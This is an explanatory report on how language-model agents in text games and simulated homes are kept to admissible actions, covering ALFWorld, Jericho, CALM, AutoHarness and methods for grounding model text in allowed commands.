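# Language models as planners for reinforcement-learning agents: action templates, admissible actions and grounding

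## What is an admissible action, and where does the language model fit?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about an environment and acts in it. The environment may be a text game, a simulated home, the surroundings of a robot or a set of software tools. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used language models to control such agents, because a model trained on a lot of text contains some knowledge of how people heat food or tidy a room. But a language model writes free text, while the environment carries out only certain commands, and only some of those at any given moment. An *admissible action* is one that the environment will carry out in its current state. Much of the design of these agents aims to keep the model to admissible actions, or at least close to them.

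### A household task

Most of the examples below use one task: heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It comes from ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text alone. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built ALFWorld by taking household tasks from ALFRED, a collection set in a 3D simulator, and recreating each scene as a text game. It has 3,553 training tasks and 274 test tasks of six kinds, one of which is heating an object and putting it somewhere. Nearly half of the test tasks take place in rooms that the agent has never visited. ALFWorld became the usual testbed for language-model agents, but it is no longer hard. Trained agents complete about 90% of its tasks, according to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026).

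The *state* is everything true of the kitchen at a given moment, including where the apple is, whether the microwave door is open, and what the agent is holding. ALFWorld stores the state as a set of simple facts. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside. The command to open the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged.

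The agent receives an *observation*, a few lines of text about what is in view, rather than these facts. In one kitchen that *RewardFlow* (2026) reproduces, the first observation lists 24 fixtures, including ten cabinets and a toaster, but gives no location for any apple, so the agent has to search for one.

An *action* is one command. If the apple is on the countertop, six are enough: go to the countertop, take the apple, go to the microwave, heat the apple, go to the garbage can, put the apple in. The *reward* is a number that measures success. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest kind, 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) also rewards intermediate goals and penalizes illegal actions.

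The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has observed. Chen and Chen write the input of a current ALFWorld agent at step t as

x_t = (g, h_t, o_t, M_t),

where g is the task, h_t the recent history of observations and actions, o_t the present observation and M_t the list of admissible actions. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its action from π(· | x_t). Since the input leaves out part of the state, the formal name for this setting is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

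Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward. This can fail when the agent writes free text and receives a reward only at the end. Shridhar and colleagues tried it with an agent that wrote its commands token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They estimated the probability of randomly producing a grammatical and fitting ten-token command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent made no meaningful progress, and they trained it to imitate an expert program instead. A large pretrained language model is far more likely to produce a suitable command from the start because it can already write sensible sentences. It still gets commands wrong, but a designer can classify the errors and prevent some of them.

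### Three places for the language model

A language model can act as a *planner*, choosing steps that other software carries out. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues built for the 3D version of ALFWorld works this way, although its text component is a small network rather than a large language model. When the text component produces "go to microwave 1", a controller searches a map for the shortest route and turns it into single moves and rotations. In other systems, the steps are carried out by learned *skills*, which are short behaviours with text labels such as "pick up the sponge". *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the model as a home robot with ten skills and instructs it to give one skill at a time.

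A planner's step can be valid in the text game and still fail when the agent tries to carry it out in the physical simulator. For example, an agent can put a large pot into a microwave in the text game, but this may be impossible in the simulator. Shridhar and colleagues found that in unfamiliar rooms their best agents solved 35% of tasks in the text game and 10% in the simulator, where detection and navigation errors also contributed to the drop.

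The language model can also be the *policy* itself and pick every action that the environment receives. This is the normal arrangement in the text version of ALFWorld. The two roles differ only slightly, since the same command "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" is a single action in the text game and a sequence of movements in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical to retrain a large model for this job, so they put past experience into the prompt and into new commands. Chen and Chen tested agents that are small enough to retrain (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), and in these agents reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights.

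The model can also be only a *proposer*, which suggests candidates while another component ranks the possible actions and chooses one. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), one language model writes a step in free-form text and a second finds the closest command the environment accepts, so "warm up the apple" might become "heat apple". Any restriction on actions has to apply to the component that makes the final choice, because a rule applied to the proposer's text does little if the ranker can pick something else.

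### Four ways for an action to fail

If the model answers "First warm the apple up, then throw it away," the parser, the program that reads commands, can't process it, even though a person would understand it. Such failures often have trivial causes. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a response counts as malformed if it lacks the tags that mark off the action or contains Chinese characters. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) lets the model send up to six commands at once, separated by commas, and the software rejects all of them if any one contains a stray "first" or "then."

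A well-formed command can still fail if it uses a verb the environment does not support or an object it does not contain. "Microwave apple 1" fails because ALFWorld has no verb "microwave", and "heat apple 1 with oven 1" fails in a kitchen without an oven. Small differences between versions can also make a command fail. The original ALFWorld command for the last step of the task is "put apple 1 in/on garbagecan 1", but *Act More, Decide Less* lists "move apple 1 to garbagecan 1" and no "put" command.

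Other commands have an unmet *precondition*, a fact that must hold before the command can run. "Heat apple 1 with microwave 1" does nothing while the apple is still on the countertop. The environment sets the preconditions, and they don't always match common sense. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the apple task, in which a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, had the apple in hand and an open microwave in front of it. The model's reasoning text included a prediction that heating would fail because the apple was not inside the microwave. The model issued the command anyway and it worked, because a single "heat" in ALFWorld covers the whole operation. The agent finished the task in 14 steps.

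Finally, an action can run exactly as intended and still be useless or harmful. Once the agent is holding the apple, going to cabinet 3 wastes a step. Putting the apple in the garbage can before heating it is worse, because the agent must take it out again, and in a real kitchen this could spoil someone's food. In some environments, a mistake cannot be undone. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a game of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which one legal push leaves a box stuck in a corner and makes the puzzle unsolvable.

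Designers can counter these failures with three main restrictions. An *action template* is a fixed command form with blanks, such as "heat (object) with (container)". An *action vocabulary* contains every command that the templates and the known objects can form, whether or not it is currently possible. A state-dependent list contains only the currently admissible actions. The table assumes that software enforces the restriction.

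| Failure | Apple example | Template | Vocabulary | State-dependent list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that the parser cannot read | "First warm the apple up, then throw it away" | prevents it | prevents it | prevents it |
| Unknown verb or object | "heat apple 1 with oven 1" | verbs only | prevents it | prevents it |
| Unmet precondition | heating an apple that is still on the countertop | no | no | prevents it |
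| Useless or harmful action | throwing the apple away cold | no | no | no |

A vocabulary drawn from many homes can include objects that are absent from the current home. A command that names one of these objects fails because a precondition is not met.

Published error counts combine some of these categories. The *action failure rate* of Che and colleagues is the share of steps at which no action was carried out, so it counts unreadable text, bad grammar and unmet preconditions together and excludes actions that ran but served no purpose. Zhao and colleagues separate commands outside the action space from those inside it, but group actions that have no effect with actions whose conditions are unmet. ALFWorld also returns the same message, "Nothing happens", for a failed command and for one that changes nothing.

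### "Admissible" and "valid"

The words "admissible" and "valid" mean different things in different environments. Suppose an agent tries to take an apple out of a closed fridge. Huang and colleagues, who worked with the simulated household VirtualHome, would call this command admissible because they use the word for any command in the vocabulary. They measure separately whether a plan can run, which they call *executability*. A plan is executable if the environment can parse it and no step violates a precondition. In work on ALFWorld, the same command is inadmissible until the fridge is open.

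*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) sets a different condition for Jericho, a platform for classic text adventures. A valid action in Jericho is one that the parser recognises and that changes the state of the game. A command to check what one is carrying would not qualify, although ALFWorld accepts it and answers. Jericho's list of valid actions therefore also excludes the useless actions in the last row of the table that have no effect, but none of the harmful ones. The prompt in *Act More, Decide Less* defines a "valid primitive action" by wording alone, as one written in any of eleven permitted forms.

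From here on, this report uses "admissible" in the ALFWorld sense, where an action is admissible if the environment will carry it out in its current state. A command that is merely well formed and known is part of the vocabulary.

### Shown and enforced lists

An agent can receive a list of admissible actions in two ways, which are easy to confuse because papers tend to describe both as "giving" the agent the list.

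With a *shown list*, the prompt lists the admissible actions and asks the model to choose one, but the model can still produce something else. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, agents fine-tuned from the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B saw the admissible actions at every turn in ALFWorld. Only 0.5% of their turns were malformed, but a further 11.8% were well-formed commands that were not on the list. The software passed these on, the environment returned "Nothing happens", and the turn counted against the limit of 50. Larger models may well do better, so the figure mainly shows that off-list commands occur. Designers handle these commands differently. In *PEARL* (2026), an off-list command triggers a different message to the model in place of the usual one.

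Showing an agent the list of admissible actions also gives it information about its surroundings. Chen and Chen point out that the list in ALFWorld includes a command to take an object from a place only when that object is visible there, so an agent could find an apple by reading the list and ignoring the description of the room.

With an *enforced list*, software applies the restriction and no action outside the list is ever executed. One method is a mask. If A(s) is the set of actions admissible in state s, the software sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest:

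π′(a | x) = π(a | x) / Σ_{b ∈ A(s)} π(b | x) for a in A(s), and 0 otherwise.

Masking does not change the policy's relative preferences among admissible actions. If throwing the cold apple away was the most probable admissible action before masking, it still is afterwards.

Li and colleagues use a mask of this kind in ALFWorld. Their system adds a component to a vision-language model that selects whole commands from a vocabulary of 5,698 instead of writing them out. The system commits to up to eight actions before it observes the environment again, but the mask covers only the first. An agent might pass the check with "go to countertop 1" and then try to take an apple that is somewhere else, and the remaining actions would still run. Li and colleagues also compiled the vocabulary from training games only, so the agent cannot choose a command that never occurred in training, even if a new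 game calls for it and the environment would accept it.

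## Where does the list of admissible actions come from?

To restrict an agent to admissible actions, software needs a list of them, and that list changes with almost every move. ALFWorld supplies the list at each step, but most environments don't, so a designer has to compute, learn or approximate it. Researchers first worked on this problem in text adventures, games in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox" and reads a description of the result.

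### Trying every command

A typical text adventure recognises about 700 words. An agent that can combine them freely into four-word commands has 700⁴ possibilities, or about 240 billion. When Hausknecht and colleagues released Jericho in 2019, they estimated that perhaps 100 million of these are grammatical and that only about a hundred change the state of the game at a given moment.

A typical game has about 200 templates with at most two blanks each, and any of the 700 words can go in a blank. That gives 200 × 700² = 98 million commands, about 2,400 times fewer than without templates, but only about one in a million would do anything.

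Jericho finds those few by trial and error:

1. It saves the current state of the game.
2. It collects the objects in play, either from the nouns in the game's text or from the object tree, which is the game's internal record of what is where.
3. It fills the blanks of a template with these objects.
4. It sends the resulting command to the game and looks for a change in the object tree. If something changed, the command goes on the list.
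5. It restores the saved state and tries the next command.

In the opening scene of *Zork*, the player stands in a field beside a mailbox. A transcript from Hausknecht and colleagues shows four admissible actions there: "open mailbox", "west", "north" and "south". After the agent opens the mailbox, the list gains "take leaflet" and "close mailbox" and loses "open mailbox".

This procedure only works if software can rewind the environment after each trial. Otherwise, the first successful trial would change the game, and every later trial would start from the wrong state.

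Finding the admissible actions by trial is also slow. With ten objects in play, a template with two blanks yields about 100 commands, so 200 such templates would need some 20,000 trials before the agent makes a move. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) noted in *Keep CALM and Explore* that computing the list takes at least as long as one pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In *TALES*, a collection of text-game benchmarks, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ScienceWorld, which simulates elementary science lessons. Their runs took about 54 hours with the admissible actions in the prompt and 22 hours without them, though longer prompts probably account for some of the difference.

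The list can also be incomplete. Some games record a command's effect in a global variable without changing the object tree, so the procedure misses the command. Hausknecht and colleagues call this rare. If the software fails to recognise an object in step 2, it never tries any command involving that object. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the model Jericho's list in a prompt, with a warning that any other action "is INVALID and will fail". This warning is too strong, because the procedure can miss useful commands and deliberately omits those that only give information.

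### What the list was worth

Hausknecht and colleagues compared four agents on 32 games and measured the share of the maximum score that each one reached.

| Agent | How it picks a command | Use of Jericho's list | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | draws from 11 stock commands, such as "north" and "take all" | none | 1.8% |
| NAIL | follows hand-written rules, helped by a language model, in a single attempt | none | 4.9% |
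| TDQN | fills in templates | only in training | 6.1% |
| DRRN | chooses from the list | at every step | 10.7% |

DRRN and TDQN both learn by reinforcement, separately for each game. In DRRN, a neural network takes the observation o and one command a from the list, and estimates Q(o, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it issues that command now. The agent then favours the commands with the highest estimates. TDQN estimates a value for every template and for every word in each blank, then combines the highest-valued template and words, so it needs no list when it plays.

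Choosing from a list is easier partly because of how these agents learn. Both adjust each estimate towards

r + γ max_a′ Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, o′ is the next observation and the maximum runs over the commands available there. The estimates contain errors, and the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. DRRN takes its maximum over the few commands on the list, while TDQN takes it over the whole space of templates and words. Hausknecht and colleagues did observe more overestimation in TDQN. TDQN also scores templates and words separately, so if "take" and "north" both have high values it may put them together as "take north".

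The gap between the two agents is at best a rough measure of how much the list helps. DRRN trained on 1.6 million moves per game and TDQN on 1 million. TDQN also had some help from the list, because its training encouraged it to prefer templates and words that appear there. In *Omniquest*, TDQN outscored DRRN by 16.8 points to 5. Many of the valid commands in that game come from the same template, so TDQN had less to search through.

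In *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Khan, Nahim and Ju (2026) trained several agents on five Jericho games, with the same recorded data and 100,000 further steps for each. DRRN with the list of admissible actions averaged 17.6% of the maximum score. A version of DRRN that chose among randomly filled templates averaged 3.6%, and in *Zork* only 1.4% of its commands had any effect. The paper's own method, DRIFT, learns which filled templates are worth considering. It raised the share of effective commands in *Zork* to 26.2% and averaged 7.3% of the maximum score, the best result without the list but less than half of what DRRN achieved with it. In *Deephome*, every agent without the list finished with 1 point out of 300, while DRRN with the list had about 18. With the list, DRRN may not even need to read the game's text, since it also plays well when researchers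 replace the text with hash codes, as a later section describes.

### Where results on these games stand now

Agents that train on individual games have made uneven progress. In *Zork*, where the maximum score is 350, DRRN scored 32.6 in 2019. Khan and colleagues cite 103.4 for XTX, a 2022 agent that also had the list of admissible actions, while *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gives 44 for two more recent agents.

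Large language models now score higher on average than DRRN, without a list of admissible actions and without training on the games. Cui and colleagues give the model a short prompt that asks for one brief command at a time, and their updated results include models from 2026. Across 54 Jericho games, GPT-6 Astra reached 24.9% of the maximum score within 100 steps and 66.9% within 500. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 20.0% and 57.0%. A walkthrough reaches 58.2% and 95.8% in the same numbers of steps. DRRN's 10.7% is only roughly comparable, because it covers fewer games and because Hausknecht and colleagues counted only valid commands towards their limit of 100 steps, which favoured their agents.

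The strongest reasoning models rarely need help writing commands that the game understands. Cui and colleagues examined these models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, at an earlier stage of their study and found that 6.9% of their commands in Jericho produced a parser error. Most of the lost points came from using up steps on rooms the models had already visited and actions that had already failed. A list of admissible actions would not have told them where to go next.

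The scores also reflect memory of the games, which are old and well documented. On the first step of *Zork*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary includes the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra scored higher than earlier models mainly because it can return to a remembered plan after something goes wrong. So a high score is weak evidence that a model could work out the admissible actions of an unfamiliar environment.

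### Preconditions written in advance

Classical planning, a branch of AI that goes back to the early 1970s, needs no trials. The designer describes the state as a set of facts and gives each action its preconditions and effects. For the apple task, one rule might read:

heat(x, m)
preconditions: holding(x), at(agent, m), microwave(m)
effect: hot(x)

If pre(a) is the set of preconditions of action a, and s is the set of facts that are currently true, then the admissible actions are

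A(s) = {a : pre(a) ⊆ s}.

Software can work out which actions are admissible without executing anything, so the environment doesn't have to be rewindable. ALFWorld, which stores its state as facts, produces its lists this way.

The weak point is that someone has to write the rules and make them match the environment. A designer who relied on common sense might require the apple to be inside the microwave, and the list would then omit a heating command that ALFWorld accepts. Applying the rules also requires facts about the current state, such as whether the fridge is closed. A simulator stores this information, but a robot in a real kitchen has to get it through its sensors, which is one reason roboticists turned to learned value functions that estimate whether an action will succeed.

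### Learning which commands to drop

An agent can also learn which commands to rule out from the game's replies. If a player types "climb the tree" where there is no tree, the game replies that there are no trees to climb. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) turns such replies into an *elimination signal*, e(s, a), which is 1 if the agent can safely rule out command a in state s and 0 otherwise. One neural network learns from the game's rewards, as in the agents above. A second network learns to predict the elimination signal, so that the agent can drop a useless command before trying it.

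In principle, the agent would learn to avoid such commands from rewards alone, but very slowly, because a refused command wastes only one step. If V is the value of playing as well as possible from here, wasting a step first is worth γV. The difference is (1 − γ)V, or 1% of V when γ = 0.99. Zahavy and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of samples needed to detect a difference ε grows at least as fast as ε⁻²(1 − γ)⁻³. Substituting ε = (1 − γ)V gives a factor of (1 − γ)⁻⁵, which is 10¹⁰ for γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but it explains the appeal of the refusal message, which gives the agent the same information immediately.

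If the agent dropped a good command by mistake, it might never try it again. Zahavy and colleagues therefore require a margin of safety. The agent eliminates command a in state s only if

θ̂_a · x(s) − c(s, a) > ℓ.

Here x(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state, taken from the second network, and θ̂_a holds the weights learned for command a. Their product is the predicted elimination signal. The term c(s, a) is a margin of error, which shrinks as the agent tries the command in similar states, and ℓ is a threshold of about 0.5. If the signal is a linear function of x(s) plus noise, then with high probability this rule never eliminates a valid command.

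This approach doesn't require a rewindable game because the agent learns during normal play, but learning uses up real moves. The agent also needs a starting set of commands. Hausknecht and colleagues objected to the fixed set that Zahavy and colleagues used, arguing that reducing a game to the commands needed to finish it requires a walkthrough or an expert's demonstration, neither of which is available for a new game.

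### Candidates from a language model

Yao and colleagues replaced the list with guesses from a language model. Their system, CALM, uses a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. They trained it on transcripts of people playing 590 text games, which gave about 224,000 examples, each pairing a situation with the command the player typed next. The training games included none of the 28 games used for testing.

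During play, GPT-2 reads the last two observations and the command between them, and writes the 30 most likely next commands. A small classifier filters out commands that the game's replies have shown to be inadmissible. DRRN then chooses among the rest and learns from the game's rewards. Yao and colleagues kept GPT-2 fixed during this stage so that it wouldn't overfit to one game.

In one scene of *Zork*, the player is in a living room with a door nailed shut, a trophy case and a large rug. GPT-2's suggestions included "move rug", which uncovers a trap door. A simpler model based on word counts suggested knocking on the door and locking the room.

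CALM's average score was 69% higher than that of the previous state of the art. In 8 of the 28 games, it even beat agents that had Jericho's list. In *Inhumane*, for example, it scored 25.7 points, while one of those agents scored 3. This is probably because an exact list includes every command that changes the game, however pointless, while GPT-2 generates commands that a person would be likely to try.

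On states taken from the walkthroughs, however, GPT-2's top 15 commands contained only about 30% of the admissible ones, and DRRN can't choose a command that GPT-2 never suggested. More candidates don't guarantee a better score either. Khan and colleagues rebuilt CALM with up to 128 candidates, which covered 72% of the admissible commands in *Zork*, though that figure is inflated because the 12 movement commands were always included. The agent still scored nothing in that game and averaged 2.4% over all five. It trained for a tenth as many steps as the original and was given a different context, so we can learn more from this result about how hard it is to choose well among many candidates than about CALM itself.

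### Code that the model writes for itself

Preconditions in classical planning are precise but take a lot of work to write. Asking a language model to guess which actions are admissible is easier, but the guesses are unreliable. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by having a language model write the rules as a program. The work began with a Kaggle chess competition, where illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. Developers usually deal with this by writing a *harness*, ordinary code that sits between the model and the game and rejects illegal moves. Each new game needs its own harness, so Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write it.

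The harness contains two Python functions. One, `propose_action`, reads the current board as text and returns a move. The other, `is_legal_action`, reads the board and a move and returns true or false. The system improves them in rounds:

1. The code plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. A run ends as soon as the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. A component called the critic collects up to five failed steps along with their error messages.
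3. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the errors and the old code, and writes a new version. If `is_legal_action` had approved the illegal move, both functions need repair. If it had correctly flagged the move, only `propose_action` does.

A repair can make the code worse, so the system keeps the old versions in a tree and can return to any of them. Each version's score is the share of its moves that were legal. The system chooses which version to refine next by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each version and picks the version with the highest value. Versions with good scores tend to draw high values, so they are picked most often, but weaker ones can still be picked. The search ends when a version makes no illegal moves or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

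During a real game, the language model suggests a move and `is_legal_action` checks it. If the check fails, the model has to try again, with a warning added to its prompt. This has much the same purpose as an enforced list, but no list exists because the function checks one move at a time.

Lou and colleagues tested the method on 145 games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games that includes chess, Sudoku and Blackjack. They left out nine games in which players talk freely. Some of the remaining games normally print the available moves. For example, chess lists all 20 legal opening moves on the first turn. Lou and colleagues removed these hints because the code could otherwise copy them.

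In test runs of 1,000 steps with ten random seeds per game, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games, so *AutoHarness* states in its abstract that the harness prevents all illegal moves. Results were slightly worse in actual play, where Gemini 2.5 Flash with the harness still made some illegal moves in 7 of 16 one-player games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, only 96.6% of its moves were legal, though this was up from 84.7% without the harness. A likely reason is that the test runs used moves from `propose_action`, whereas in play `is_legal_action` had to judge the language model's moves, which may be illegal in ways that the code's moves never were.

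The legal-move rate also doesn't count legal moves that a checker wrongly rejects. In chess, a player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved, which a picture of the current board doesn't show. A checker that always rejects castling could still get a perfect score, although it would take a useful move away from the player. Lou and colleagues do not report how often their checkers reject legal moves.

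Fewer illegal moves led to better play. In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches each, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the harness won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a harness. The table shows results for the 16 one-player games, where rewards run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Average reward | Lowest legal-move rate in any game |
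|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with harness | 0.745 | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 0.844 | 77.8% |
| Code only | 0.870 | 100% |

The gain from the harness is modest and uneven. In Peg Jump, a puzzle in which pegs jump over each other, the average reward of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.325 to 0.782. In Bandit, where the player must find the best of several options with random payoffs, it fell from 0.398 to 0.208. Nearly all moves in Bandit were already legal, so the harness had almost no illegal moves to prevent, and with 20 matches per game, some of the drop may be chance. Stronger models also have less to gain. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 games without any harness.

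The last row of the table shows a more extreme version, in which the code chooses every move and no language model takes part in the game. Lou and colleagues changed the score that guides the search for this version. Code that makes an illegal move gets 0, and all other code gets 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the reward at the end of the game. The code that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes is therefore scored on how well it plays as well as on whether its moves are legal. The search took longer, 89 rounds on average. The resulting programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640. On average, the programs also did better than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, but they did worse in five games and better in only three, and most of their lead comes from Peg Jump and the Fifteen Puzzle.

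### When a trial cannot be undone

Unlike Jericho, AutoHarness doesn't need to save and restore the game at every move, but it must restart the game many times, and learning a single game can take thousands of trial moves. The environment must also clearly indicate when a move is illegal. ALFWorld would be an awkward case because its "Nothing happens" message is ambiguous. The text that the code reads must also contain the information that determines whether a move is legal. A function that receives only the current observation can't determine whether there is an apple in a closed fridge.

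Lou and colleagues tested their method only on games, where a restart erases every mistake. It is less clear what would happen if trial actions had lasting consequences. Refused actions may do little damage. If a booking system rejects a request because the date is missing, nothing has changed, and the error message is feedback the method can use. Accepted actions are riskier because the instructions for `propose_action` call for a valid random action, so once the code starts to work, the rest of training consists of carrying out random legal actions. One of these might put the apple in the garbage in a real kitchen, or delete a customer's records in a company's software. Jericho's procedure would be worse still, because it carries out every admissible action it can find.

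The obvious remedy is to train the checker on a copy of the environment, such as a simulated kitchen or a test database, and then use it in the real one. The checker could be wrong wherever the two differ, as ALFWorld's text game and 3D simulator do. The method should work almost unchanged with software that can check a request without carrying it out. Where neither option is possible, the checker could learn from records of past actions, though these would cover only what people or agents had already tried. A designer could also write the preconditions of the few most dangerous actions by hand.

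Being able to undo a move is valuable even in games. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 25 classic text adventures and found that they did notably better when they could return to any earlier point in the game. This is partly because these games, like those in Jericho, contain legal moves that make winning impossible. A legality checker allows such moves, and an agent that can't go back may not discover the mistake until much later.

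## How is a model's text turned into an action the environment accepts?

A language model may write "warm up the apple" where the environment expects "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", so even with a complete list of admissible actions, software still has to turn the model's output into a command on the list. Four methods are common. The software can translate the text to the nearest allowed command, score every allowed command with the language model, mask tokens as the model writes so that it can produce only allowed commands, or reject a bad command and ask again. All four work with any set of commands, whether it is a whole vocabulary or a list for the current state.

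| Method | Main cost | If no allowed command fits |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | a quick comparison with each allowed command | picks the nearest one anyway, unless a threshold stops it |
| Score | language-model computation for each allowed command | picks the least unlikely one |
| Mask | a check of the model's token vocabulary at every token | makes the model write an allowed command anyway |
| Reject and ask again | another call to the model for each attempt | repeats up to a limit, then needs a fallback |

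### Translating to the nearest command

This form of translation comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested in 2022 how well language models could plan household tasks without extra training. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open". Combining each action with the objects it allows gave 47,522 commands. The planner was either OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 or its 12-billion-parameter code-writing model, Codex.

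The system builds a plan one step at a time:

1. It searches 204 tasks with known plans for the one whose name is most similar to the new task, and puts that task and its plan in the prompt. For "Apply lotion", it picks "Shave".
2. The planner writes several candidates for the next step.
3. A smaller language model, Sentence-RoBERTa, converts each candidate and each command in the bank into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a phrase.
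4. The system compares the embeddings and chooses the command with the highest score.
5. It adds that command to the prompt, in place of the planner's own wording, and returns to step 2.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. If f(â) is the embedding of the candidate â and f(a) is the embedding of the command a, then

C(â, a) = f(â) · f(a) / (‖f(â)‖ ‖f(a)‖).

The cosine similarity of two phrases' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the phrases differ in meaning. "Get the milk out" should be much closer to "grab milk" than to "open curtain".

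Similarity alone would treat a far-fetched candidate the same as a sensible one. The score therefore also includes the planner's own confidence:

score(a) = max over â of [ C(â, a) + β · P(â) ], where P(â) = (1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}).

Here w_1 to w_n are the tokens of the candidate, and P(â) is their average log probability, which is zero at best and more negative for less likely text. The weight β sets how much P(â) affects the score. If β is 0.3, a candidate with similarity 0.80 and average log probability −0.5 scores 0.65, while one with similarity 0.85 and average log probability −2 scores 0.25.

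Step 5 keeps errors from building up. If the planner writes a compound step that no single command covers, the system replaces it with a command before the planner continues. The planner can then supply whatever is still missing. The plan ends when the best score falls below a threshold ε, or when more than half of the candidates are empty. Without the threshold, the system would always return some command, even when none fits.

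### What translation gained and lost

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 88 tasks in seven simulated homes. They checked whether each plan could be executed in the simulator and asked ten people whether it would complete its task.

| Source of the plan | Executability | Judged correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3, translated | 73.1% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
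| Codex, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% | 7.2 |
| Codex, translated | 78.6% | 54.9% | 7.1 |
| People, using VirtualHome's commands | 100% | 70.1% | 9.7 |

The gain in executability is large, but translation alone doesn't account for all of it. Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured executability again:

| Component removed | GPT-3 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 78.6% |
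| Translation | 36.0% | 31.5% |
| Choice of a similar example | 60.8% | 50.9% |
| Step-by-step correction | 40.1% | 55.2% |

Without translation, GPT-3 still reached 36.0%, compared with 7.8% using free text and a fixed example. The choice among reasonably modern embedding models made little difference. With GPT-3 as planner, four versions of BERT and RoBERTa gave between 68% and 78%, while averaging older word vectors gave 47%.

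Correctness fell for several reasons. Sentence-RoBERTa was poor at matching compound instructions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", to a single short command. Some plans also stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks actions or objects that the task needs, so nothing in the bank scored above the threshold. Early stopping is consistent with the step counts for GPT-3, whose plans became more than two steps shorter on average, but not for Codex, whose correctness fell ten points even though its plans stayed about the same length.

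Some of the drop probably comes from VirtualHome's limited vocabulary. People who wrote plans with its commands scored only 70.1%, and GPT-3's translated plans came close to that. In free text, GPT-3 could mention any object or action. The size of the 11.7-point drop is also uncertain, because with ten judges the standard errors for GPT-3 were 6.4 and 8.4 points.

Translation can't bring executability to 100% because the bank lists actions regardless of the current state. It contains "grab milk" even when the milk is behind a closed fridge door. The simulator can parse every translated step, so the plans that still failed must have violated a precondition. Even a small error rate per step makes many plans fail. If steps fail independently and about 96% of them are possible, a 7.4-step plan succeeds 73% of the time. The planner also received no observations, so it couldn't learn that the fridge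 was closed.

Comparing the text only with the commands that are admissible now would prevent these failures. *InquiTree* (2026), a test of how AI agents conduct scientific research, does this with the moves available in its current state, and treats the text as invalid if none qualifies. But the nearest admissible command may be the wrong one, because similarity in meaning doesn't account for what has to happen first. If the fridge is closed and the model writes "grab milk", the closest match might be "grab cup", while the useful action is "open fridge".

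Later systems often add a separate check that each action is possible in the current state. *Dobby* (Stark, Chun and colleagues, 2023) matches GPT-4's output to a service robot's actions by embedding, then checks the plan against preconditions written in advance. In one example, the model planned to pick up an apple and a Coke before bringing either to the user, although the robot can hold only one item. The software repeatedly took the earliest remaining action whose preconditions held and updated its record of the state, until no steps remained. As a result, the robot delivered the apple before picking up the Coke. *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses VirtualHome and a second simulator, gives ordinary code a larger role. The language model writes down goals, such as a cup on a table, and the code works out the commands, including the ones that open containers or move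 the agent closer.

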